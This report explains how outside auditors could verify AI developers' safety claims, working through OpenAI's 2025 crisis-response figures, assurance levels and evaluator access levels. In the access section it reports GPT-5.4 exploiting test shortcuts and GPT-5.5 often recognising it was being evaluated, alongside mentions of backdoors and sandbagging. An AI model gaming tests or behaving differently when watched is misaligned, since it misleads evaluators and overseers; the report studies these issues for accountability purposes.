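# Outside audits of AI developers' safety claims and evaluators' access to models

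## What an outside audit of safety claims is, and why it is asked for

AI developers publish claims about how safely their systems behave, and they mostly test those claims themselves. In an outside audit, an organisation that the developer does not control checks the claims using the developer's non-public information.

OpenAI published a claim of this kind on 27 October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, after an update, its models' answers about suicide and self-harm fell short of the company's own standards an estimated 65% less often. In OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on the subject, the new version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, behaved as the company wanted in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version.

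Outsiders can check little of this today. Anyone can open ChatGPT, write what a suicidal person might write, and score the replies. A programmer can do the same in bulk through the developer interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model. These tests show how the current product behaves, but they can't confirm the 65% figure. OpenAI estimated that figure from real conversations, which outsiders cannot read, and it compares two versions of a model, from August and October 2025. The announcement also doesn't give the starting rate, so a 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The 91% would be easier to check because it comes from a fixed set of test conversations, but OpenAI uses those internally, and an outsider without them can only build another set and hope it is about as hard.

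### The basic terms

A safety claim, such as OpenAI's 65% figure, is a developer's statement that a product behaves safely, that a safeguard works, or that its staff followed a safety procedure.

An evaluation is a test that measures what a model or product does under stated conditions. In one published on 31 August 2026, the non-profit Transluce simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers, and looked at 14 kinds of behaviour. Newer models did much better with users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut requests, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide.

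Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true. To verify the 91%, someone would have to obtain OpenAI's test conversations and scoring rules, rerun the October model on them and compare the results. Transluce's findings are some evidence for OpenAI's claim, but they do not verify it, because Transluce wrote its own conversations and chose its own behaviours to score. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026), a report on the Transluce study, adds that most models were too willing to help with farewell notes even when the user's distress was apparent. A model could have that fault and still score 91% on a test that contained few such requests.

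*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition of an audit. Auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare the developer's systems and practices with relevant standards. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing of this kind did not yet fully exist at the end of 2025. The closest example they found was a review by METR, a non-profit, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. They count that review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, which rank how much confidence an audit supports.

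It also matters whether the auditor is examining the model, the consumer app or the company. The model is the trained system that produces the text. The app is the finished product, which combines the model with safeguards such as filters and crisis-line banners. The company decides what to test, when to release and what to do after something goes wrong. OpenAI's October announcement contains claims about all three. The 91% figure is about the model. The wider access to crisis hotlines and the routing of sensitive conversations to a safer model are about the app. OpenAI's promise to include emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies in its standard tests before future releases is about the company.

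Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that some content had got past its blocking system, usually because the classifier (a program that rates how dangerous a piece of text is) had underestimated the severity. A tester who reached only the bare model through the API would have missed that fault, and a tester who used only the app could not tell whether the company had run the tests it promised. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole after examining a part in isolation.

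### Who takes part

Developers hold most of the evidence, so every audit arrangement starts with them. Several belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that is cautious about outside checks. According to its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), these checks complement the work of internal teams and may help to confirm a safety claim "in appropriate contexts".

Four outside evaluators come up repeatedly. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether the most advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks to society. It began inside the Alignment Research Center, another research group, according to the EA Forum's *METR* entry. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive the people who use them, and SecureBio works on biological threats. Transluce, based in San Francisco, ran the crisis study described above.

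Government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have examined models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems that the tests found. Ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, cooperate through a network set up in November 2024. The members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and turned its work towards the science of evaluation (*NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026).

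The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. It covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to its own *Governance* page, so evaluators are writing the standard for their own trade. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) counts twelve member organisations and objects that many of them share staff and funders and that they have deep ties to the AI industry.

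The other body is AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI and worked on policy there, launched it in January 2026. He writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it aims to make outside auditing of the most advanced AI "effective and universal". AVERI does not perform audits itself. Brundage told Kahn (2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*) that it is a think tank and that accounting firms, testing companies or start-ups could do the auditing.

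Regulators can compel developers to give access that everyone else has to request, though the laws allowing this are recent and uneven. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors do most of the auditing, while governments set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent or misleading audits. Users have no role in this process, although the claims are about their safety.

### How many users the crisis claims concern

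In the October 2025 announcement, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million at the time, so the estimate amounts to about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI's percentage is a share of users, though some news reports gave the figure as 1.2 million conversations. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap somewhat.

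The number of people has probably grown. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users in September 2026. If the share has held steady, that would be 1.5 million people a week.

It is harder to say whether the share was right in the first place. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially, because rare events are difficult to count. A detector sensitive enough to catch most real cases will also flag people who are in no danger. With 800 million users, a detector that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand would add about 800,000 people to the weekly count. Only OpenAI has the conversations needed to work out how often its detector errs, so the best-known figure for the size of the problem is another company claim that outsiders have to take on trust.

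One case shows why the wording of a claim matters too. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts she kept from her parents, her friend and her therapist. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it.

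Her death came before the October update, so it isn't evidence against OpenAI's 65% figure, but it is relevant to what the company says now. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR in August 2026 that ChatGPT responds to people at risk by, among other things, "connecting them with local crisis resources such as 988". Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told the same reporter that someone who intends to die needs to reach a human trained in assessing suicide risk. If "connecting" can mean displaying a phone number, a chatbot can do what OpenAI describes without the person ever reaching a trained human. Before running any tests, an auditor has to decide whether to check that the chatbot displays the number or that the person reaches someone trained.

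### Why publishing the evidence does not settle a claim

Brundage and colleagues favour more publication by developers, but they argue that it is not enough on its own. Developers sometimes do publish their tests. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, an open set of test conversations it developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Outsiders can examine and criticise it, which they could not do with the test behind the 91%.

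Some of the evidence has to stay confidential. The best evidence of how ChatGPT treats suicidal people is what they have written to it, which should not be made public. Developers also hold back details that would help someone defeat a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues note that companies withhold their analyses of how an attacker might use AI to build chemical or biological weapons. Publishing the exact settings of a self-harm filter would carry a similar but smaller risk. An outside evaluator can sometimes work around this by asking developers for information that a member of the public could not get. For the Transluce study, Fried and Mills write, developers scanned a week of their users' chats and passed on anonymised patterns, which Transluce used to make its simulated users more realistic.

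Other evidence is open to inspection but hard to interpret. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 model responses in serious mental health situations, and found that they agreed with one another on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. Publishing the responses would let more people form an opinion, but reaching a verdict would still require someone competent to set the criteria and apply them consistently.

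The developer also picks the test, the comparison and the results that go into the announcement. OpenAI's clinicians found that the new GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers on suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o, an older model, while the automated test compared the new GPT-5 with the previous GPT-5. The *ChatGPT* report by the German technology site heise noted the switch and called the reason for it unclear. There may well be an innocent reason, but a reader of the announcement cannot find out. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely lets anyone tell whether a company has softened or left out its bad results. They add that a company racing to release a product has a motive to do so, and that safety teams can come under pressure to sign off early.

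I would not want to oversell the alternative, and neither do its advocates.

The public still has to trust the auditor, and other industries show how that can go wrong. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed after professional auditors had reviewed their accounts, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Audits also cost money and require an agreed standard, which barely exists for crisis conversations. Anyone can examine published evidence, so the case for auditing rests on the evidence that nobody can publish, which is a large part of what matters for safety claims about suicidal users.

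### From voluntary testing to embedded evaluators

Outside testing of advanced AI began as a voluntary practice that no law required. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would put new systems through internal and external testing before release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after launch. At a workshop that October, the evaluator Rumman Chowdhury complained that companies still "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). An OpenAI manager at the same event said the company invited volunteers and specialists to try to break its systems, sought expert assessments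 from bodies such as the government institutes, and helped to fund independent research. Outside access was still limited in December 2025, when Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary customer and that those with more worked under confidential contracts. They also found that nearly all assessments were done only once, although the products kept changing.

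The companies' own position changed in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk all called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to that of its own staff. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations replied on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They welcomed the idea but set conditions, including that evaluators keep editorial control and that no payment depends on what they find. They also asked companies not to treat embedding as a substitute for public transparency or for wider access by independent researchers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that the White House preferred to let the industry find ways to police itself,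 and that there was competition over who would do the evaluating. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI and signed the letter, told Curi that what the companies were doing was good, but "only based on their goodwill".

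## Turning a safety claim into a question an auditor can answer

Even an evaluator who works inside a company has to know what to look for. Developers write their safety claims for the public, and the wording often allows several readings, some of which may be true and others false. The auditor therefore has to start by rewriting the claim so that evidence could disprove it.

In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) ask what exactly a company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They argue that a high score shows only that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, though some developers treat it as proof of scientific reasoning. Claims about how a chatbot responds to users in crisis can also go beyond what was tested. An auditor can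 count how often the chatbot displays a crisis-line number, but can't count how often it "responds safely" until someone has decided which replies are safe.

### Breaking a claim down

For a claim about crisis handling, the auditor should work through eight steps and write down the answers before testing anything:

1. Copy the claim word for word from the developer's own page, with its date and footnotes.
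2. Fix the product version, including the filters and settings around the model.
3. Name the users it covers, by age, language and country.
4. Define the behaviour, with a rule for borderline replies.
5. Choose the measure: what to count, and out of what total.
6. Set the threshold that the result has to reach.
7. State the conditions, such as how long the conversations run and how openly the user expresses distress.
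8. Say which result would refute the claim.

An auditor should copy the claim from its source because other people drop qualifiers when they repeat it. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* presents the 91% as an improvement in "suicide-related responses" from 77%. That sentence leaves out that OpenAI's own software scored difficult test conversations against OpenAI's own rules. The auditor also has to specify what result would refute the claim before running the test, because an auditor who has already seen the data can nearly always find a reading of the claim that fits.

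### OpenAI's 65% figure as a worked example

The subtitle of OpenAI's October 2025 announcement gives a range of 65–80% for the reduction in replies that fall short across psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. Further down, OpenAI reports that it observed an estimated 65% fall in the rate of replies about suicide and self-harm that "do not fully comply with desired behavior under our taxonomies" as it introduced "additional safeguards and the improved model". The taxonomies are OpenAI's internal guides to good and bad replies.

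| Element | What OpenAI published | What an outsider still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Version | GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 as the baseline; an improved model plus extra safeguards | A list of the safeguards and the date each one started |
| Users | No breakdown | Age, language and country |
| Behaviour | Full compliance with the taxonomies | The taxonomies, and how they treat serious faults |
| Measure | An estimated rate of non-compliant replies | The starting rate, the sample size and the detector's error rates |
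| Threshold | A relative fall of 65% | A margin of error and an acceptable final rate |
| Conditions | Real use of ChatGPT | The dates of measurement, and the length and severity of the conversations |

It is hard to specify which version of ChatGPT the claim covers, because the app was changing as well as the model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) identifies the two models as gpt-5-aug-15 and gpt-5-oct-3. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. On 28 September, Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had begun testing this and that the system could switch models mid-chat. Some of the 65% may therefore come from sending people to a different model, and an auditor who reran only the two named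 models would miss that effect. OpenAI has since changed the app again by adding safety summaries, which aim to help ChatGPT recognise risk that only becomes clear over time.

The definition of the behaviour could hide serious faults among less serious ones. Suppose that the August version gave 100 faulty replies, of which 95 left out a crisis line and five explained a method of suicide. If the October version gave 35 faulty replies, including the same five, the rate would have fallen by 65% with no improvement in the most dangerous replies. The announcement doesn't suggest that this happened, but it doesn't rule it out either, so an auditor should count serious faults separately.

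The measured failure rate depends on the software that flags the conversations. Let *p* be the share of flagged conversations in which the user is at risk, and *f* the share of those that the model handles badly. If the model handles all the false alarms well, the measured rate is *p* × *f*. With *p* at 50% and *f* at 10%, that is 5%. If OpenAI then made the software more sensitive and *p* fell to 25%, the measured rate would halve to 2.5%, although the model had not improved. OpenAI doesn't publish *p* for either period.

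How much data the auditor needs also depends on the missing starting rate. Suppose the auditor checks 1,000 conversations from each period. If the failure rate fell from 10% to 3.5%, the auditor would find about 100 failures and then 35, and could estimate the fall at between 49% and 76% (95% confidence interval). If it fell from 1% to 0.35%, the auditor would find about ten failures and then three or four, too few to show that the rate had fallen.

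The 91% is a separate claim, and an outsider can learn something about it just by comparing the announcement with the addendum, which OpenAI published on the same day. Their scores for psychosis and mania and for emotional reliance agree, apart from rounding, but their scores for self-harm don't. In the announcement, the self-harm score rises from 77% to 91%. In the addendum, it rises from 87.4% to 93.3% on self-harm intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% on self-harm instructions. No average of 87.4 and 80.5 can come to 77, so OpenAI must have used different conversations or different scoring. The addendum's scores measure whether a reply avoided content that OpenAI's policy forbids, which may be an easier test than full compliance with the taxonomies. The choice of test affects the size of the improvement. Failures fell by 61% on the announcement's figures, but on the addendum's they fell by 47%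 for intent and 44% for instructions.

OpenAI also built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model that was no better overall but failed on different cases would score higher on such a set. An auditor should run both models on new conversations that nobody chose with either model in mind.

Outsiders can at least use their own measures to check the direction of change, as Transluce did for suicide. For delusions, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built a test from real transcripts, so their results don't depend on a developer's choice of conversations.

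A testable version of the claim might read: "Among ChatGPT's replies to adults writing in English whom clinicians judge to be at risk of suicide, the share that broke the October 2025 taxonomy was at least 55% lower in late October than in late August." The auditor and OpenAI would have to agree beforehand on the 55% threshold, which allows for error in OpenAI's estimate. Clinicians would then score random samples from both periods by the same rules, without knowing which period each reply came from. The claim would fail if the whole margin of error around the measured reduction lay below 55%. OpenAI would have to supply the taxonomy and the conversations, and the samples would have to include some conversations that its detector had not flagged.

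### Four questions that clients run together

The rewritten claim is about whether OpenAI's number is accurate. A client may instead want to know whether the number supports the company's conclusion, whether the company followed its own safety policy, or whether that policy is good enough. These questions need different evidence, and their answers can differ.

OpenAI concludes that its model now more reliably responds well to people with thoughts of suicide. If the 65% figure is accurate and the taxonomies describe good responses, it would support that conclusion, but not the broader one that ChatGPT is safe for a suicidal person. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest asking whether a test covers all the relevant cases, agrees with an established standard, and gives results that carry over to other settings. They also suggest asking whether it measures what it is supposed to measure, and I think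 crisis tests are weakest here. Compliance with a taxonomy is a property of the reply, and the announcement contains no data on whether the person was safer afterwards.

Checking whether a company followed its own policy means looking at what its staff did. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) worked out how an outsider could do this for safety frameworks, which are companies' written policies for keeping severe risks at an acceptable level. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025. Several of the researchers, including Homewood, work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They prefer the word "review" to "audit" because the company sets its own rules and audits tend to be more formal and give more assurance.

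Vague promises are the main difficulty. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, a promise it could hardly break. A reviewer can grade such promises as written, which takes few resources but leaves a lot to the reviewer's opinion. Homewood and colleagues also describe a more demanding method, in which the company turns each promise into controls, specific actions or processes that a reviewer can mark "yes" or "no". For instance, to keep a safety argument accurate after release, the company might name two people to monitor it and review the possible threats every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls. A company can instead have its processes graded on a five-step maturity scale, from improvised to optimised, though reviewers rarely use such scales to judge compliance.

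For example, OpenAI promised in October to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard tests. Controls for this promise could include running both tests on the final version before each release and ensuring that whoever approves the release has seen the results. A reviewer could use an organisation chart to find out who was responsible and internal reports to check whether the tests took place. The reviewer could also interview staff about whether anyone took notice of the scores, and rerun a test to check the reported score. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may hold back in interviews because they fear retaliation or stand to gain from a release. A reviewer who read only the organisation chart and the published policy could easily pass a company that had stopped following the policy.

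But OpenAI did not promise a minimum score, so it could run both tests, get bad results, release the model and still pass the compliance review.

Homewood and colleagues separate compliance with a policy from the policy's adequacy, meaning whether it would keep the risk acceptable if everyone followed it. To judge the adequacy of a crisis policy, a reviewer would need clinical expertise and a standard from outside the company. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that its sponsor has since revised, also addresses adequacy. The July text defined an assessment as a licensed outside body's review of whether a developer's framework and practices were adequate for catastrophic risks.

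Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promised an independent review of a risk report when the model was "highly capable" and the company had "significantly redacted" the report, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The limit to catastrophic risks matters to anyone commissioning a crisis audit, because Anthropic could pass such a review without the reviewer looking at how Claude, its chatbot, treats a suicidal user.

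### Judging a company by one part of it

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an auditor can commit an abstraction error, and all of them could affect a crisis audit.

The auditor may examine only the safest product. OpenAI could pass an audit of its default model while some users were still talking to an older one. The product may also change after the audit, for instance when an engineer relaxes a filter. Parts that work when tested separately may still fail in combination. If the model and the filter each check one message at a time, both may miss a risk that builds up across forty messages. Finally, the company may protect its public app well but leave the trained model open to theft, and a thief could then run a copy without the app's safeguards.

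Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole, including its models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. An auditor with the budget to examine only crisis handling can't do that, but can name the parts examined and list the assumptions under which the findings would apply to the rest.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

At each higher AI Assurance Level (AAL), the auditor gets more access and relies less on the company's word.

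**AAL-1, limited assurance**, takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one system. The auditor tests several versions of the model through the API with safety filters on and off, reads a limited set of internal documents and interviews a few key staff. This can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests detect and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor assumes that the company's statements are true, so would miss deliberate concealment. In a crisis audit, the auditor could test the August and October models on new conversations but would have to accept OpenAI's reported 65%. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000.

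**AAL-2, moderate assurance**, takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor sees records of decisions and past incidents, interviews staff in several departments, reruns a sample of the company's own tests and confirms that the model under audit is the one in use. This can expose negligence and selective reporting. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could properly check the 65%. The list of typical access doesn't include users' conversations, so the contract would have to add them.

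**AAL-3, high assurance**, is a multi-year commitment. Auditors can inspect every model's internals, question all relevant staff and follow major decisions as the company makes them, and someone other than the company pays them. They should be able to uncover most concealment, such as a bad crisis result that staff left out of a report. They assume that their monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

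**AAL-4, very high assurance**, is designed to work even if the company is cheating and has ample resources to do it. Separate teams make unannounced inspections, and hardware checks confirm what the company's computers have been doing. The company should be able to evade detection only through a method nobody has thought of or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. It would be hard to justify for a crisis audit.

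In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, mainly because the tools weren't ready. To rule out hidden models, auditors have to account for a company's use of computing power, which is technically hard. Systems that let outsiders test a model without being able to copy it had worked only on small models that no customer used. The field also hadn't agreed on how large a change to a product should cancel an earlier finding. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon.

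Embedded evaluators could have some of the access that AAL-3 requires, but probably not for crisis handling. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends starting instead with the risks of companies' internal use of AI: how they monitor their own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. A commissioner who wants the 65% checked should aim for AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, with AAL-1 as the minimum for the rest.

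### How a buyer might misread a level

An assurance level describes how deep the audit went, not how safe the product is. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

A higher AAL means more certainty about an audit's findings, which may themselves be bad. Suppose a school authority is choosing between two chatbots, one with an AAL-2 audit and the other with an AAL-1 audit. The AAL-2 auditors may have established with little doubt that the first chatbot mishandles one suicidal conversation in ten, while the AAL-1 auditors found nothing seriously wrong with the second in three weeks. The authority would then have strong evidence of a serious problem with the first chatbot but know rather little about the second.

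Financial auditing has a similar problem, which Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap." The public thinks an audit guarantees there is no fraud, but auditors promise much less. The abbreviation AAL may add to the confusion, since in computer security it already stands for Authenticator Assurance Level.

An auditor might also examine some risks much more thoroughly than others, spending four months on cyberattacks and two days on self-harm, and a buyer who saw only "AAL-2" would not know. Findings can also go out of date quickly, particularly at AAL-1. Before relying on a level, a buyer should ask which claim the auditor checked, on which version and when, and what the auditor found.

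## Choosing the access an evaluation needs

An ordinary account is enough to check whether ChatGPT displays a crisis line, but checking the 65% figure requires access to users' conversations. Evaluators should therefore decide what access they need for each question separately. France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security similarly advises evaluators who are short of time, access or expertise to work out first which decision the results will inform, according to a summary by its British counterpart, UK AISI.

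Better access reduces both false negatives and false positives. For tests of dangerous abilities, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines a false negative as an ability that the evaluator misses and a false positive as one that the evaluator overestimates. In a crisis audit, a false negative would be a harmful behavior that goes unnoticed, and a false positive would be a reported fault that users never encounter.

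OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a false positive that METR caught in its own evaluation. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time it would take a person. GPT-5.4 at first appeared to manage tasks of about 13 hours. People who reviewed the runs found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

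### From the public app to staff interviews

Evaluators can best check whether ChatGPT directs people to local crisis resources by testing the public app. If they test only the model without the app, they may miss a banner that fails to appear, or report a harmful reply that a filter would have blocked. Evaluators can't always choose their access. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), a Canadian study, could test Meta AI only as a consumer product because it had no public API. The rate of harmful responses in the audit ranged from under 2% on the most resistant developer system to about two-thirds on the most permissive consumer system. Such a gap can't show how much the app contributes unless both systems use the same model.

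The API suits claims about the model, because an evaluator can fix the version and run thousands of conversations. Running that many matters when a fault is rare. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in 1,000 conversations, an evaluator who types 100 conversations by hand into the app has a 90% chance of seeing none. The evaluator would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

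Filters can hide a weakness in the underlying model. A developer can avoid this by switching them off for the evaluator or by supplying a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request. If the model does well only with the filters on, a claim that its training produced that behaviour is false. An evaluator who tests it only with filters may think the model is more restrained than it is, and another company's app could use the same model without them. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers of cyber and biological risks used models with and without safety measures. A crisis audit rarely needs the helpful-only model, since ordinary users never talk to it.

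Many models also produce reasoning text before they answer, most of which users don't see. This text can reveal that a model has recognised a test. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead the company to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered almost everything correctly, so it did not seem to be underperforming on purpose. But Apollo found that 52% of the reasoning samples showed clear signs that the model suspected an evaluation, against 0% in a comparison condition. A chatbot that recognises a simulated user might likewise behave better than it would with a real one, and an evaluator who saw only the replies would record a false negative. Reasoning text isn't a complete record of how a model reaches an answer, so the absence of such signs is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test.

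Deeper access lets evaluators examine the model's internals. It can include log-probabilities, the model's figures for how likely each next piece of text is. An evaluator can use these to calculate how likely the model is to start a reply with "Dear Mum" when someone asks for a farewell note, without generating thousands of replies. Evaluators can also read activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further to bring out hidden behaviour. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare testing without such access to doing biology without a microscope. They are concerned with faults such as backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour and that ordinary questions may never set off. Most crisis claims are about replies, so an auditor can usually check them without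 access to the model's internals.

Only usage data can show how often something happens to real users. Without it, an evaluator may write test conversations that are blunter than real ones and miss failures that occur only when a user hints at distress. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but these did not let it count failures in real chats. If a company shares nothing, an evaluator can ask users instead, as Moore and colleagues did when they built their test from transcripts of people who reported harm. Such transcripts show what a failure looks like but not how common it is, because people come forward when something has gone wrong.

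To check a company's published score, an evaluator needs the company's internal test results. OpenAI once told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. A company could disclose more by describing its methods, sample sizes and margins of error, or by handing over full reports and transcripts. An evaluator would need the full reports and transcripts to check the score, because without them it could not tell whether the company had run five tests and published the best two.

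Evaluators can use documents and staff interviews to check claims about procedure, such as OpenAI's promise to add emotional reliance to its standard tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that documents describe a system's intended design rather than how it operates. An evaluator who has only documents could therefore approve a safeguard that was never switched on.

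### The three Access Levels

Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define "appropriate". It mentions three standards that could count: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match an Access Level (AL) to each standard, and every level includes all the access in the one before it.

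| Level | Access to the model | Information | Testing time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Replies and reasoning text, filters on or off, helpful-only versions | The model's standing instructions, topics in its training data, how its filters work and perform, assurances about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Log-probabilities, filter responses, fine-tuning | Tool settings, detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
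| AL3 | Full view of the internals and filters | Full test reports and transcripts, detailed training data, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the results. In January 2026 they judged AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading developers, but they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full access to the internals of a closed model. These recommendations rest on their own reading of the Code, which they admit is open to interpretation, and they warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply with it.

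These levels are easy to confuse with the AI Assurance Levels, but an AL describes only what the evaluator receives. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) adopted the AL labels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* but moved raw reasoning text and the model's standing instructions from AL1 to AL2. The two sides of a contract that promises "AL1 access" could therefore expect different things, so it is safer to list the items the evaluator will receive.

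A bigger problem for a crisis audit is that none of the levels includes users' conversations. Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for evaluating dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a weapon. An auditor with full AL3 access could inspect the whole network and still be unable to check the 65%.

### Time as a form of access

Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, and a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have allowed more than that by January 2026. In one week, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they rarely have time to design new ones or to find out whether a surprising result came from the model or a bug.

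Since then, what evaluators can see has changed more than how long they have to test. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI said it was giving evaluators advice on how to get a model's best performance, and reasoning text where they needed it. It asked them to report how much time and computing they had used, but set no minimum testing period. In September, company heads called for embedded evaluators, who would not depend on a short window before each release if companies gave them continuing access.

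Evaluators can run out of computing power before they run out of time. When UK AISI raised the limit on how much text a model could process in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the new limit. The institute would have underestimated the danger if it had tested only at the lower limit.

A longer evaluation may require the developer to delay a release and assign staff to help. The model may also change during that time, so that the evaluators end up testing a version the company never releases. Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation, since log-probabilities give a steadier estimate from fewer samples. Extra documents help less, because evaluators with little time can't read them.

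### What developers stand to lose

Hurel and colleagues provide the most detailed account of the risks of giving outsiders access to models. They wrote it for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, and drew on 39 experts, including people from AI developers. Google, which would itself have to grant such access, supported the project, though the paper carries a notice that its views are not necessarily Google's.

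In their access-risk matrix, they rate eight kinds of access for dangers such as theft, tampering and accidental exposure. They rate a danger high if an attack would be much harder without that access, medium if the access helps, and low if it contributes only indirectly. Permission to change a model's internals has the worst ratings, with high ratings for tampering, bypassing safeguards, harmful use and access that continues after the evaluation ends. Permission to read the internals rates high for theft and accidental exposure, while internal test results rate high only for accidental exposure.

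These ratings come from expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical. The ratings also don't account for what the public can already do. Asking a model questions is rated a high risk for getting round safeguards, but anyone with a ChatGPT account can do that, so an auditor testing the public version adds very little risk.

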